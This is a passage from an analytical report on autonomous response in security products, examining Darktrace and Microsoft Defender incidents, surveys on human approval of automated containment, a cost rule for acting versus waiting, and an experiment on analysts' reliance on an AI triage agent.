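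The first 30 minutes of enforcement expired long before the server fetched the script. Had enforcement still been active, it might well have stopped the fetch, because the server had to contact an unfamiliar address. It was less suited to stopping the web requests that carried the intruder's files and commands, because an internet-facing server normally accepts connections from unfamiliar addresses. Rayner and Finn don't say which blocking method the product used. If it relied on resets, it may not even have stopped the suspicious DNS lookup that triggered enforcement.

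Their appendix lists eleven alerts from response models, without times. The product therefore probably took other actions between the first enforcement and the arrival of Auto-Color, but those actions didn't keep out the script or the malware. There is stronger evidence that the final block worked. The control server had the same address as the machine that delivered Auto-Color, so it had been online recently, and the connections more likely failed because of the block than because the server was offline. Even then, the restrictions stayed in place because analysts extended the actions.

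Rayner and Finn say only that the customer gained time to "investigate and remediate", but their description of the malware shows that this took a lot of work. Auto-Color had probably run with full administrative rights. With those rights it installs a library that Linux loads into almost every program, and blocking its connections doesn't remove the library. The customer had to clean or rebuild the server, delete the intruder's other files, fix the flaw in SAP NetWeaver and find out what the intruder had done during a day of running commands. Rayner and Finn say the 30-minute enforcement let normal business continue, but they don't record which legitimate connections the product allowed or blocked.

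### How surgical is enforcement?

A data sheet from Darktrace calls autonomous response "a fundamentally surgical technology", because it only has to enforce the pattern of life of an infected device or compromised user. This description fits a security camera that sends video to one recorder well. If an intruder uses the camera to scan the network, enforcement can stop the scan without interrupting the recording, because the camera's normal activity rarely changes and looks nothing like a scan.

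A failover is much harder. Suppose a flood cuts the power at a company's main data centre, and its applications move to a backup site. The standby database server there has done little for months except receive copies of data. Within minutes, hundreds of machines connect to it, it contacts systems it has never used, and administrators log in from home.

The product wouldn't necessarily respond, because a response model has to classify the activity as threatening, not merely new. But new connections, large transfers and remote administration are also common when an intruder spreads through a network. If the product enforced the standby server's pattern of life, it would allow copies from a site that has lost power and block the applications that the company now needs. Enforcing the group pattern would help if Darktrace had grouped the standby server with the main database servers, but not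 if the group contained only other standby machines. Even a block limited to 30 minutes could last too long for a company that can tolerate only 15 minutes of downtime.

This example is hypothetical, but detection software does flag similar activity as suspicious. BTW Media's *Darktrace is only as strong as the anomaly decision*, a trade commentary, lists migrations, unusually large backup jobs and recovery tests among the legitimate events that can look abnormal. A network security engineer described a milder case to PeerSpot. A developer copied files to a cloud service while setting up a new application, and Darktrace raised an alert because he had never done this before. Staff asked him and found the work was legitimate. If the product had enforced his computer's pattern of life, the copy would probably have failed.

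A customer can suspend enforcement before a planned recovery test, but in a real emergency someone has to remember to do it while the main site is down.

An intruder who stays within a compromised account's usual behaviour creates the opposite problem. If the intruder controls a payroll clerk's computer and reads the same records the clerk reads, at the usual times, the product detects nothing unusual. Even if staff enforced the pattern of life manually, it would still allow the intruder's connections. The product may detect the intruder when they do something new, such as sending the records to an unfamiliar address. But if the clerk regularly uploads payroll files to a cloud service, an upload to the intruder's account on the same service may also look routine.

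Administrators' accounts are especially difficult, because their normal work includes connecting to many machines and running commands on them. In the ransomware case Heinemeyer described, the remote-administration traffic stood out because the infected device didn't normally communicate with the other machines that way. The same traffic from an administrator's computer might have been ordinary.

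An intruder with valid credentials can still look abnormal. In May 2023 intruders abused legitimate administrative credentials at a customer in the Netherlands, and Darktrace says its product was the only one there that detected and contained the attack. It first detected traffic from a file server that had been inactive for some time, so intruders who chose a busy server would have avoided that particular warning.

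BTW Media points out that a baseline that adapts too slowly produces noise, while one that adapts too quickly may come to treat malicious behaviour as normal. Faster learning would shorten the disruption after a failover, but it would also help an intruder who changes the account's behaviour gradually. "Surgical" is therefore a fair description when a device's behaviour is narrow and stable and the attack clearly departs from it, but not during an emergency or when an intruder copies the user's routine.

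Darktrace was more cautious with investors. Its *Registration Document*, published in April 2021 before the company's stock market listing, says Darktrace must respond to attacks without disrupting customers' systems. It warns that algorithms may be flawed, datasets may be insufficient, and AI that fails to work as expected could harm business operations. Companies list risks broadly in such documents to protect themselves, so the warnings don't show that these failures had occurred. But they contradict the launch announcement's unqualified assurance that Antigena does not affect normal operations.

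### What users report about tuning and disruption

Users disagree about how long the product takes to become reliable. A consultant told PeerSpot that it gives accurate alerts after one or two weeks of learning. The head of technology operations at Pobl Group said it took three to six months to become fully effective. The consultant deploys Darktrace for customers and may have an incentive to make it sound easy, but the networks may also have been very different.

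Tuning takes staff time. A network security officer wrote in G2's *Darktrace / NETWORK Reviews* that the product generated many alerts in the first few months, and the security team spent significant time checking them and adjusting the system. Another reviewer, who had used it for two years, said the work was continuous and probably required a SOC team. A third said the product missed a deliberate UDP scan until Darktrace built a custom model for it.

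Reports of automatic blocking are mostly favourable. A lead support engineer said on G2 that it reacts fast and "usually gets it right", but complained that the product sometimes misclassifies devices when their network addresses change and attributes one device's activity to another. Such a mistake could undermine pattern-of-life enforcement, because the product might restrict a laptop to a printer's normal behaviour. A user in manufacturing wrote that false positives are very rare, but that when one occurs, staff need the IT department to bring them back online.

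The network security officer who reviewed the product called some of its decisions opaque, which makes incidents hard to explain to executives or compliance staff. The officer also credited autonomous response with cutting the time to contain an attack from hours to minutes.

These reviews are more independent than Darktrace's own material, but they don't provide an error rate. G2 had 46 reviews with an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, while Darktrace claims more than 10,000 customers. None of the reviewers quoted here gave the number of automated actions or the share that staff reversed. When they complain of false positives, they often mean unnecessary alerts rather than mistaken blocks.

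Almost all detailed reports of attacks come from Darktrace, which chooses which ones to publish. It has an obvious reason to pick attacks that its product stopped, and little reason to describe mistakes, such as quarantining a hospital server. Heinemeyer joked that when Antigena stops an attack at once, there is hardly anything left to write about, which also affects which attacks get reported. His detailed account of an attack escalating exists because the customer hadn't allowed the product to act alone.

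Darktrace's published customer stories omit how many of the product's decisions staff reversed, according to BTW Media. In one story it cites, Vulcan Steel reported an average autonomous response time of 30.5 seconds. BTW Media advises buyers to test the product on their own networks and to record false containment, reversed actions and interruptions to business as well as the attacks it catches.

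## Why many customers keep a person in the approval step

*How Darktrace Could Have Stopped a Surprise DDoS Incident* (Sosa, 2022) describes an infection that took hold while a product in human-confirmation mode waited for approval. On 10 August 2022, a Darktrace customer in the Asia-Pacific region put a new device online. The device apparently accepted SSH logins from the internet, and over the next five days it received thousands of failed login attempts, probably from programs guessing passwords. On 15 August, an attempt seems to have succeeded.

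| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | Someone logs in from an address associated with web scanning, stays for about an hour and a half and uploads 3.3 megabytes |
| 06:07 | The device downloads a ZIP file from an Iraqi site that is new to almost everyone on the network |
| 06:36 | Darktrace proposes blocking all the device's outgoing connections for an hour |
| 06:59 | The device downloads two programs disguised as text files |
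| 07:01 to 07:04 | The device repeatedly tries to reach outside control servers |
| 08:54 | The customer quarantines the device by hand |

The two programs were probably XorDDoS, malware that makes infected computers flood a target with traffic in denial-of-service attacks. Darktrace made its proposal 23 minutes before the malware arrived, but the customer didn't act until almost two hours after it arrived.

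Sosa, who works for Darktrace, goes too far in writing that the attack would have been "entirely prevented" in autonomous mode. The block would probably have stopped the download at 06:59, because the device fetched the malware through an outgoing connection. But the intruder had logged in more than six hours earlier and had already uploaded something. A block on outgoing connections also leaves incoming ones open, so the intruder could have logged in again and copied the malware directly onto the device.

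The block would have expired at 07:36, 78 minutes before the customer acted, though Darktrace's product might have extended it or started another. Darktrace's SOC warned the customer because the malware was trying to reach its control servers. If the block had kept the malware out, that warning might have come later or not at all, and the intruder would still have had a working login.

The wait also did less damage than it could have. The customer's firewall seems to have blocked the connections to the control servers, so the malware's operators probably couldn't send it commands. Darktrace kept detecting connection attempts, hundreds of thousands in total, until the customer removed the device around 7 September, more than three weeks after the quarantine.

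Sosa suggests that nobody was at work to approve the block, which is likely given the time, 06:36. But staff can miss proposals during much longer attacks, as they did in the five-day ransomware attack Heinemeyer described.

### How AAA Washington moved away from confirmation

AAA Washington, a US association that provides roadside assistance, insurance and travel services, began with the same setting. In *Why AAA Washington Chose Autonomous Response*, a guest article on Darktrace's blog, Nichols (2022) explains that his security team had no round-the-clock response procedure and wasn't confident it could contain an attack at 3 a.m. Advisers recommended an outside SOC, but Nichols doubted that technicians who watched hundreds of other networks would learn the details of his.

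The association bought Darktrace to fill that gap, but the association was "naturally risk-averse" and at first required an operator to approve every action, so the gap remained at night. Nichols says the product took about two weeks to learn the network, and the team soon found that the actions it proposed were accurate and caused minimal disruption.

The team's caution made sense. In the first week, Darktrace reported that a backup appliance was sending a gigabyte of data to a data centre on the other side of the country every other night. The transfers were legitimate, but the team had not known about them. Automatic blocking would have interrupted the association's backups, and the team might have struggled to work out what had stopped.

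Darktrace's undated customer story *AAA Washington* says the team later let the product act alone "in certain areas" of its systems as the proposals became more accurate. The story's closing summary calls this a "fully autonomous model". The more specific description is probably right, which would mean the association kept some areas under human control.

Darktrace adds that the product took no undesirable autonomous action there in more than two years, but doesn't say how many actions it took. If a product has taken *n* actions without a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence), which is 10% after 30 actions and 1% after 300. Nichols also says that the product never did anything as drastic as quarantining a device, so a clean record would be little evidence of how safely it isolates servers.

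Other customers have moved in stages too. Darktrace's *Protecting the Experience* describes a hospitality company that began with alerts only and then allowed automatic action in low-risk situations. Staff kept control of higher-risk devices and parts of the network until the company had tuned the product, after which it extended autonomous response more widely. Heinemeyer calls confirmation a "starter mode", and Darktrace says that many organisations leave it within weeks, but doesn't say how many never do.

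### How common confirmation is

Most organisations appear to require approval. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports a survey about how much autonomy AI has in respondents' SOCs. Only 14% said that it could act independently, while 70% said that it could act with human approval and 13% that it could only recommend. Another 2% gave AI no role in decisions, and 1% weren't sure. Answers varied by job:

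| Role | Acts independently | Acts with approval | Recommends only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief information security officers | 18% | 75% | 5% |
| IT managers | 15% | 71% | 12% |
| Security architects | 9% | 61% | 25% |
| Threat analysts | 9% | 58% | 27% |

Darktrace and AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries online in October and November 2025, according to Darktrace's *Over Three-Quarters of Security Professionals Concerned About AI Agent Risk* (2026). Darktrace suspects that executives believe their defences are more advanced than they are. If so, the overall figure of 14% is too high, because most respondents held leadership roles. However, the respondents may simply have worked at different kinds of organisations.

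The question's top category required only that AI could take "some" remediation actions, so it includes companies that let AI act alone on a single minor kind of threat. Because the question was about AI, a respondent whose firewall drops traffic according to fixed rules may not have counted it, although that is automated response too.

Darktrace gives a very different figure for its own customers, saying that 85% of them "deploy detection and autonomous response in parallel". This means only that they have both features in place, whether the product acts alone, needs approval, or acts alone on laptops at night and needs approval at all other times. The victim of the XorDDoS infection would presumably count towards the 85%, since it had autonomous response deployed and waiting for approval.

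Tines, which sells software for automating security work, surveyed 70 security leaders and practitioners and published the results in a sponsored Cybersecurity Dive article, *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn't* (2026). Of the respondents, 64% used AI to detect threats and 26% used it for containment, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. The 26% includes people whose AI waits for approval. Only 9% described their use of AI as heavily integrated, with autonomy to act on some decisions, but 91% planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. Tines cautions that the results describe the respondents and not the industry. Even in a random sample of 70, a figure of 26% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

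The closest thing to independent evidence comes from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation whose instructors write its surveys, although vendors sponsor some of them. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), sponsored by the security company Backslash, covers 536 people at organisations that were using AI or planning to. In the survey, 39% listed automated incident response among their uses of AI, but only 7% of those with AI in use called their deployment fully autonomous. Only 37% were confident in AI to make incident response decisions without a person involved, and 30% trusted it to confirm that a threat was real.

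*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a separate SANS survey of 444 people in security operations. It found that 79% used AI or machine learning tools, but fewer than half of those users had made the tools part of a defined SOC workflow. The results of both SANS reports fit Darktrace's finding that unattended action is uncommon, but they can't confirm the 14% figure because neither report gives the share of organisations that require approval before containment.

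### Reasons to require approval

Tines gives the example of a service account (an account that a program uses) that supports a company's payment processing. The security operations center detects suspicious activity on the account, and an AI agent recommends disabling it. The agent may be right that an intruder controls the account, but disabling it could stop customers from paying.

The SOC often doesn't know what depends on an account or a machine, and a high risk score doesn't show whether a block will pause a background task or shut down the checkout. Even a precise action can have side effects. In *Beyond the AI Kill Switch*, Petrov (2026) describes a laboratory test of Darktrace's product. The product flagged an ordinary request for a list of running servers because of its unusual timing, then disabled one access role in a cloud system. This stopped one tool without shutting down the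 AI agent that used it, but Petrov warns that other tools sharing the role could also lose access. He advises customers to check for such dependencies, and to require confirmation for some actions while letting others run automatically.

A person can prevent this kind of mistake if they have information the product lacks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers built while working inside a SOC. They observed that analysts relied on local knowledge to make their final decisions, so they designed the assistant to gather evidence and draft reports, and left the decisions to the analysts. An analyst who knows that a server is being moved that weekend can recognise strange traffic as part of the move, while one who doesn't has only the product's explanation to go on.

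It may also be unclear who is allowed to approve a block. The SOC monitors the payment system, but another department usually owns it and answers for its downtime. Tines recommends that security staff and the owners of each service agree beforehand when immediate containment is acceptable, including when the evidence is incomplete or the approver can't be reached. External SOCs face the same problem. In the XorDDoS case, Darktrace's analysts sent warnings, but the customer carried out the quarantine. Darktrace's analysts extended the restrictions themselves in the Auto-Color intrusion.

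A manager may also require approval to avoid personal blame, even when the organisation would be better off without it. If a product shuts down the payment system, colleagues will usually blame the one manager who allowed it to act alone, whereas if an intruder gets further while a proposed response awaits approval, people mostly blame the intruder or the whole team. The surveys have no figures on this motive, so its importance is hard to judge.

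An approval also shows auditors who approved an action and when, although it doesn't prove that the person examined the evidence. In Darktrace's survey, 92% said they needed to understand how a defensive AI tool made decisions before they could trust it, and 74% were limiting its autonomy until its explanations improved. Yet 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. Perhaps they could follow the explanations but doubted that an auditor or an angry executive would accept them. Among Bromiley's respondents, the most common challenge was transparency and trust in AI decisions, named by 40%.

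Many teams have also seen AI tools make mistakes. About two-thirds of Bromiley's respondents said an AI security tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had happened more than 20 times. Only 17% tracked the false positive rate as a formal metric, so few teams can estimate how often such mistakes would lead to wrong blocks.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

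A simple rule can help decide which actions should wait for a person's approval. Suppose a product detects a possible attack and could block it now or ask a person first. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *D* the extra loss the attacker causes during the wait, and *C* the loss caused by a wrong block.

If the product acts at once, it causes a loss only when the threat is not real, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it waits, the organisation loses *D* whenever the threat is real, so the expected loss is *p* × *D*. Acting at once is better when

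*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

The rule assumes that the block stops the attack and that the person eventually makes the right decision. It also leaves out harms that are the same either way, such as the disruption from a correct block.

In the first of two invented examples, an intruder on an office laptop causes $4,000 of damage an hour, and isolating the laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work. In the second, an intruder on a payment server causes $40,000 of damage an hour, and isolating the server by mistake costs $500,000 in lost sales and recovery work. In both, someone answers a proposal within 15 minutes during the day and after five hours at night. Only one detection in ten is a real attack, so *p* is 10%.

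| Device and time | *D* | *p* × *D* | (1 − *p*) × *C* | Better choice | Act at once if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, day | $1,000 | $100 | $180 | Wait | 17% |
| Laptop, night | $20,000 | $2,000 | $180 | Act | 1% |
| Payment server, day | $10,000 | $1,000 | $450,000 | Wait | 98% |
| Payment server, night | $200,000 | $20,000 | $450,000 | Wait | 71% |

At night it makes sense to isolate the laptop immediately, even though nine out of ten such blocks will be wrong. During the day the product should wait for a person to review the same detection, because someone can respond quickly. This supports the common choice to let a product act alone only outside working hours. For the payment server, the product should wait day or night unless its evidence is very strong.

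A narrower action can change the result for the server. Suppose the product blocks only the server's connections to one unfamiliar address, and a mistake costs $5,000. At night the threshold falls from 71% to about 2%, or to about 5% if the narrow block prevents only half of the damage. A company may find it easier to choose an action whose mistakes cost less than to buy a detector good enough to justify the broader one.

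The numbers are hard to obtain. The score a product gives an alert is usually not a probability, and a vendor's precision figure, such as the one Microsoft publishes for its automatic attack disruption, is an average over many customers. A company can estimate the probability itself by checking how many past proposals of the same type were correct. The owner of a service can often estimate *C*, but *D* depends on what the intruder does next. The rule also treats every dollar of loss as equally bad, so a small company that could not survive a ransomware attack should give *D* more weight than the rule does.

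In the XorDDoS infection, acting at once was probably the better choice. The device had been online for only five days, so an hour without outgoing connections would probably have done little harm. The firewall later limited the damage, but nobody deciding at 06:36 could have counted on that.

### How well people check proposals

Requiring a person's approval assumes that the person decides correctly, and a Microsoft experiment casts doubt on that. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, asked 167 professional security analysts to sort reported emails as malicious or harmless. One group of 56 saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent. A control group of 52 worked without AI. The other 59 received the emails in the order the agent had chosen but didn't know that an agent was involved.

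The agent had classified every email in Bono's collection correctly, so he planted errors. In each analyst's queue of 25 emails, he changed the verdict on one harmless email to malicious and the verdict on one malicious email to harmless. He wrote plausible explanations for the false "harmless" verdicts. The table gives the share of analysts' decisions that matched the agent's verdict. The control group couldn't see the verdicts, so its figures show how often people reach the same answer unaided.

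| Agent's verdict | With the agent's advice | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

A "malicious" verdict is the closest equivalent to a proposed block, and analysts accepted 54% of the agent's wrong ones. Bono concludes that they did not rubber-stamp these verdicts, because the control group made the same mistake almost as often and the difference was not statistically significant. But each analyst saw only one email that the agent had misjudged this way, so the experiment can't rule out substantial over-reliance. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that the agent's advice could have lowered the error rate by 13 percentage points or raised it by 25.

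If a product proposed 100 blocks, 80 of them correct, and approvers behaved like Bono's analysts, they would approve about 70 of the correct blocks and 11 of the wrong ones. Bono told the analysts that the agent's malicious verdicts had about this accuracy. Approval would prevent nine wrong blocks but also reject ten correct ones, and the share of blocks that were correct would rise only from 80% to 87%. That could be worthwhile for payment servers, where each wrong block is extremely expensive, but it would not be for laptops at night, even before counting the delay.

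Imperfect approval also changes the cost rule. If the approver accepts 54% of wrong blocks, waiting avoids only 46% of their cost. For the payment server at night, the probability of an attack needed to justify blocking at once falls from 71% to about 53%, and it would fall further if the approver also rejected correct blocks. The approval figures come from analysts reviewing emails, who spent less than a minute on each on average. Bono also gave them four points for finding a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, which encouraged them to judge emails malicious. People deciding whether to shut down a payment server would probably take more care.

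Over-reliance was clearest in the opposite case, when the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless. Of the analysts who saw its verdict, 46% missed the attack, compared with 17% of those working without AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this kind of error as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. The report adds that the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is held accountable. In human-confirmation mode, the equivalent mistake is to assume that there is no attack because the product hasn't proposed any action.

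*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in SOC roles. Most of them rejected language models for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. They said false alarms had been their usual problem, but their fear of missed attacks grew as they delegated more work to these models. Crowley likewise considers an analyst who trusts a bad tool more dangerous than the tool itself.

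Microsoft's product closes emails it considers harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono argues that showing them would add little, because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. Results from his control group suggest another solution: having some people review cases without seeing the agent's verdict. They would catch more of the attacks it misses, but they would also raise false alarms. Without the agent's advice, analysts wrongly judged about 35% of the ordinary harmless emails to be malicious.

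The analysts in the experiment had only 25 emails to sort, and Bono rewarded them for accuracy. An analyst in a busy SOC may face thousands of alerts a day. Research on approval under such pressure comes mostly from outside security. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) examines how software practitioners respond when AI assistants ask for permission to act. It finds that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. Approving code changes differs from approving the isolation of a machine, but a tired analyst can do either for the same reasons.

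This matters for any company that, like AAA Washington, uses a period in which staff confirm each action to decide whether a product is ready to act alone. If staff approve nearly everything, the product may be very accurate, or the staff may have stopped checking. The company can find out which by later investigating a random sample of the proposed actions, including those that staff rejected or never answered.

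Companies also need to decide what happens when nobody answers. In both of Darktrace's cases the product did nothing, so silence had the same effect as a refusal. Tines warns against the opposite arrangement, in which silence becomes "accidental permission". The cost rule suggests different defaults for different machines. For an office laptop at night, a company could let the product act if nobody objects within a few minutes. For a payment server, the product could call a second approver and keep to a narrow block in the meantime. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are difficult to reverse. People are more likely to give these requests proper attention if the product no longer asks about every laptop.

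## Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender's automatic attack disruption disables accounts and cuts off machines while an attack is under way. It runs in autonomous mode from the start, so customers don't go through a trial period like AAA Washington's. Microsoft justifies this mainly by saying that it holds containment actions to a precision of at least 99%.

### From separate alerts to one incident

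Defender includes an agent that runs on laptops and servers, and other products that monitor user accounts, email and cloud applications. Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page. The email product flags the message that contained the link, the account product detects a sign-in from a new country, and the cloud product records a new inbox rule that deletes replies from the finance department. An innocent employee could cause any one of these alerts, but if all three involve the same account within an hour, an attacker is probably trying to redirect a payment.

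Microsoft divides the process into three stages:

1. Defender combines signals from devices, accounts, email and applications into a single incident.
2. It identifies the accounts and devices that the attacker controls.
3. It orders the relevant products to contain or disable them.

Several kinds of model contribute to the verdict, including neural networks, small language models and graph models that analyse connections between things such as accounts and machines. Microsoft builds and updates the detectors itself, whereas many automation products leave customers to write their own rules.

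Defender can combine only the signals it receives. According to Microsoft's setup instructions, a detector that relies on signals from cloud applications needs the product that monitors those applications, and mailboxes must log events such as changes to inbox rules. Appel, who tests Microsoft's security products and writes about them, still sees customers who have set up some components incorrectly. Attack disruption is on at those companies, but it can do less than their staff may assume.

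### What each action blocks

| Action | Where Defender enforces it | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | On the other machines that run Defender's agent | Their traffic with the suspicious device | The device's traffic with machines that lack the agent |
| Isolate device | On the compromised device itself | Nearly all its network traffic | Its link to Defender, plus any services the customer has exempted |
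| Contain user | On every machine that runs the agent | Some or all of the account's access to those machines | The account's use elsewhere, such as cloud email |
| Disable user | In the company's directory of accounts | New sign-ins that rely on the directory | Some sessions that were already open |

Containing a device is most useful against machines without the Defender agent, which intruders often use as a base. Defender can't control such a machine directly, so it instructs devices with the agent to block that machine's traffic. If Defender hasn't identified the device, it can block the device's IP address.

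Isolation requires an agent on the compromised device. Microsoft added isolation to attack disruption because blocking an account isn't enough once malicious code is running on a machine and has other ways to communicate. The company says isolation also interrupts credential theft and rapid encryption, but this is true only where they depend on the network. A program already on a laptop can still encrypt local files or collect stored passwords, although it can't send the passwords anywhere.

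To contain a user, Defender sends every machine with the agent a policy that names the account. According to Microsoft, which introduced this action in 2023, the machines can then refuse the account's sign-ins, block its remote access to files, filter the remote commands it sends, and end its open sessions, depending on the attack. These policies don't depend on a domain controller, whereas an intruder who has taken one over can re-enable an account that was disabled in the directory.

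On a Sunday evening in June 2023, intruders attacked an industrial engineering company, working mostly from machines without Defender's agent. About half an hour later, they used a stolen account to try to encrypt other machines' files over the network with the Akira ransomware. Defender had already flagged the account as compromised and contained it, so the machines with the agent blocked the attempt. The intruders tried again later that day with other accounts, and Defender protected the same machines again. Microsoft doesn't claim that machines without the agent escaped encryption.

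Two months later, intruders at a medical research laboratory reset the password of a domain administrator's account at about 4 a.m. on a Friday. They used the account to scan the network and open a remote session on a database server. Containment stopped the scan. But Microsoft didn't add the ability to end open remote-desktop sessions until September, so the laboratory's SOC had to end the intruders' sessions on two servers itself. The SOC also disabled the account by hand, because the laboratory didn't use the Defender product that could have done so automatically.

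Appel staged a similar attack on a test network that did have this product. Defender contained and disabled the stolen administrator account, and contained a second account that the attacker had created as a spare. Appel writes that user containment ends automatically after 12 hours. A disabled account can stay disabled for weeks, but some companies run scripts that automatically re-enable every current employee's account. Microsoft warns that this can undo Defender's action in the middle of an attack.

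### Limits on servers and critical systems

In TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender 365*, a Microsoft representative said that everyone applauds if the product isolates machines and stops ransomware, but if there was no ransomware, the product itself has disrupted the business. For that reason, Microsoft at first excluded key systems from the feature.

Automatic isolation still applies only to workstations. Microsoft lists it as a preview feature and says it covers only devices involved in the incident and ends after a time limit. Staff can release a device sooner. According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, they select the device or account in the incident view and click to release or enable it. This is quick if they have finished investigating, but an early release may let the intruder back in.

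Domain controllers need different treatment because nobody in the company can sign in normally without them. *Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) describes narrower blocks for these machines and for the servers that assign network addresses and look up names. Defender bases each block on the server's role and restricts only the functions the attacker is abusing. For example, it might block certain remote commands to a domain controller while letting it continue to check passwords.

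Narrower blocks also need less evidence to justify them, as the previous section showed. Microsoft says even weak signals on critical systems need investigation, because these systems have less routine activity and alerts on them are more significant.

The restriction to workstations doesn't cover accounts. Defender won't automatically isolate a payment server, but it could disable a payment system's service account, which is the risk in Tines's example. A customer who wants to prevent this has to exclude the account in advance.

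### What customers can turn off

Microsoft called attack disruption "on-by-default" in October 2023, and Appel confirms that it needs no separate activation once a customer has the right licence and has set up the products. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to exempt user accounts, groups of devices and IP addresses, though Microsoft advises against doing so. Exempting a group of devices also affects Defender's other automated investigations and repairs, so a company that wants to protect a fragile machine from a wrong block may lose some of those functions too.

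Customers can turn the whole feature off only by opening a support case and briefly explaining why. Defender then continues to raise alerts but takes no automatic action.

Attack disruption has no documented mode that waits for human approval. Administrators can give a group of devices a "semi" automation level, at which Defender asks for approval before it carries out some or all repairs, but attack disruption still acts on those devices without asking. To exempt the group, administrators must choose "no automated response".

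This makes the surveys in the previous section harder to interpret. A security manager may sincerely believe that the company's AI acts only with approval, even though Defender can disable accounts there without it.

### What 99% precision permits

Microsoft tests a new detector in audit mode, in which it reaches verdicts but doesn't act on them. This resembles the simulation mode that NIST described for network sensors, except that the vendor runs the trial and decides whether the detector has passed. Microsoft then releases successful detectors in stages, so it can notice a bad one before it reaches every customer. It keeps measuring them after release, and its staff respond to unusual behaviour around the clock.

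A detector may take containment actions only if its precision, measured on real customers' data, stays at 99% or higher. At 99%, 100 of every 10,000 actions are wrong.

That is a demanding standard. If every action were 99% likely to be correct, the cost rule would favour acting at once unless a wrong block did more than 99 times as much harm as the attacker could do during the wait. Even the payment server in the earlier example would qualify for immediate action, since its threshold was 98% during the day and 71% at night.

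But an average over all customers isn't the probability at any one of them. Suppose that in a year a detector takes 99 correct actions and one wrong action for every 100 customers. Its precision is 99%. Suppose also that wrong actions are equally likely everywhere, while attacks are not:

| Customer | Correct actions per year | Wrong actions per year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked five times a year | 5 | 0.01 | 99.8% |
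| Attacked once in 20 years | 0.05 | 0.01 | 83% |
| Never attacked | 0 | 0.01 | 0% |

For the customer that intruders attack once in 20 years, an 83% chance that an attack is real would justify isolating the payment server at night but not during the day. The percentage is low because of the base-rate problem: attacks on this customer are rare. But this customer also suffers very few wrong actions, one per century in this example, so the low percentage matters only if a single mistake would be very expensive.

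Precision also doesn't account for missed attacks. A detector that stops 99 of 10,000 attacks with one false positive has the same precision as one that stops 9,900 with 100 false positives. Microsoft gives no figure for the share of attacks that attack disruption misses, and requiring stronger evidence before acting usually raises that share.

The figure also doesn't reflect how much harm each error causes. Locking out an intern for an hour counts the same as disabling the account that processes a company's payments.

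Microsoft also checks the accuracy of its detectors itself, using machine learning, correlation across its products and expert judgement to sort their verdicts into true and false positives. It cites no outside audit of the results. Correlation across products also triggers the actions, so the same misleading evidence could cause a wrong block and then lead Microsoft to count it as correct. Expert review reduces this risk, but Microsoft doesn't say what share of the actions experts examine.

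Whether customers later re-enable an account is an imperfect check on whether disabling it was correct. Microsoft says that SOCs re-enable most disabled accounts after analysing the incident, but in one example 44% were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft concluded that nobody needed those accounts any more and that disabling them had made the organisation safer. That is plausible, because companies often forget to close old accounts, but an account may also belong to someone on leave or to a program that runs once a quarter. Re-enabling an account doesn't prove that the block was a mistake either, because staff also do it after replacing a stolen password.

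### The QNET incident

QNET is a direct-selling company with a small SOC. Microsoft used an attack on one of QNET's workstations in 2026 to demonstrate automatic isolation. A user opened a malicious file, which started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that can run scripts. Intruders often use such programs because their presence on a machine isn't suspicious.

| Time | Event | Time since first alert |
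|---|---|---|
| 08:30 to 09:22 | The user opens the file, and mshta.exe downloads a second malicious program | Up to 53 minutes before |
| 09:23:20 | The second program runs, and two detection engines respond within the same second | 0 seconds |
| 09:25:02 | Defender decides to isolate the workstation | 102 seconds |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation | 116 seconds |
| 09:25:28 | The isolation is complete | 128 seconds |

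Defender spent 102 of the 128 seconds reaching a decision and 26 carrying it out. It chose isolation because the incident involved one machine and showed no sign of spreading, and malicious code was already running under the user's account. Nobody at QNET had to act during this time.

The 128 seconds begin with the first alert. If the user opened the file at 08:30, the attack had been under way for more than 53 minutes before that alert, and for over 55 minutes when the isolation took effect. If the user opened it at 09:22, the isolation took effect about three and a half minutes later. Microsoft's separate list of the attacker's techniques gives a third time, about 09:23:20, for the opening of the file and the start of mshta.exe. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, so the delay before detection is uncertain.

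Microsoft writes that Defender cut off the attack before the second program could "establish persistence", meaning set itself up to survive a restart. By Microsoft's timeline, the program had been running for about two minutes. The evidence that it was preparing for persistence is activity in RunMRU, a part of the Windows registry that records commands typed into the Run box. An entry there doesn't start a program again, and the activity fits equally well with a user who was tricked into running a command.

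The evidence for containment is better. Microsoft observed no further downloads after the isolation and no attempt to reach other machines at any point. A program without a connection can't receive new instructions, so isolation probably ended the intruder's control.

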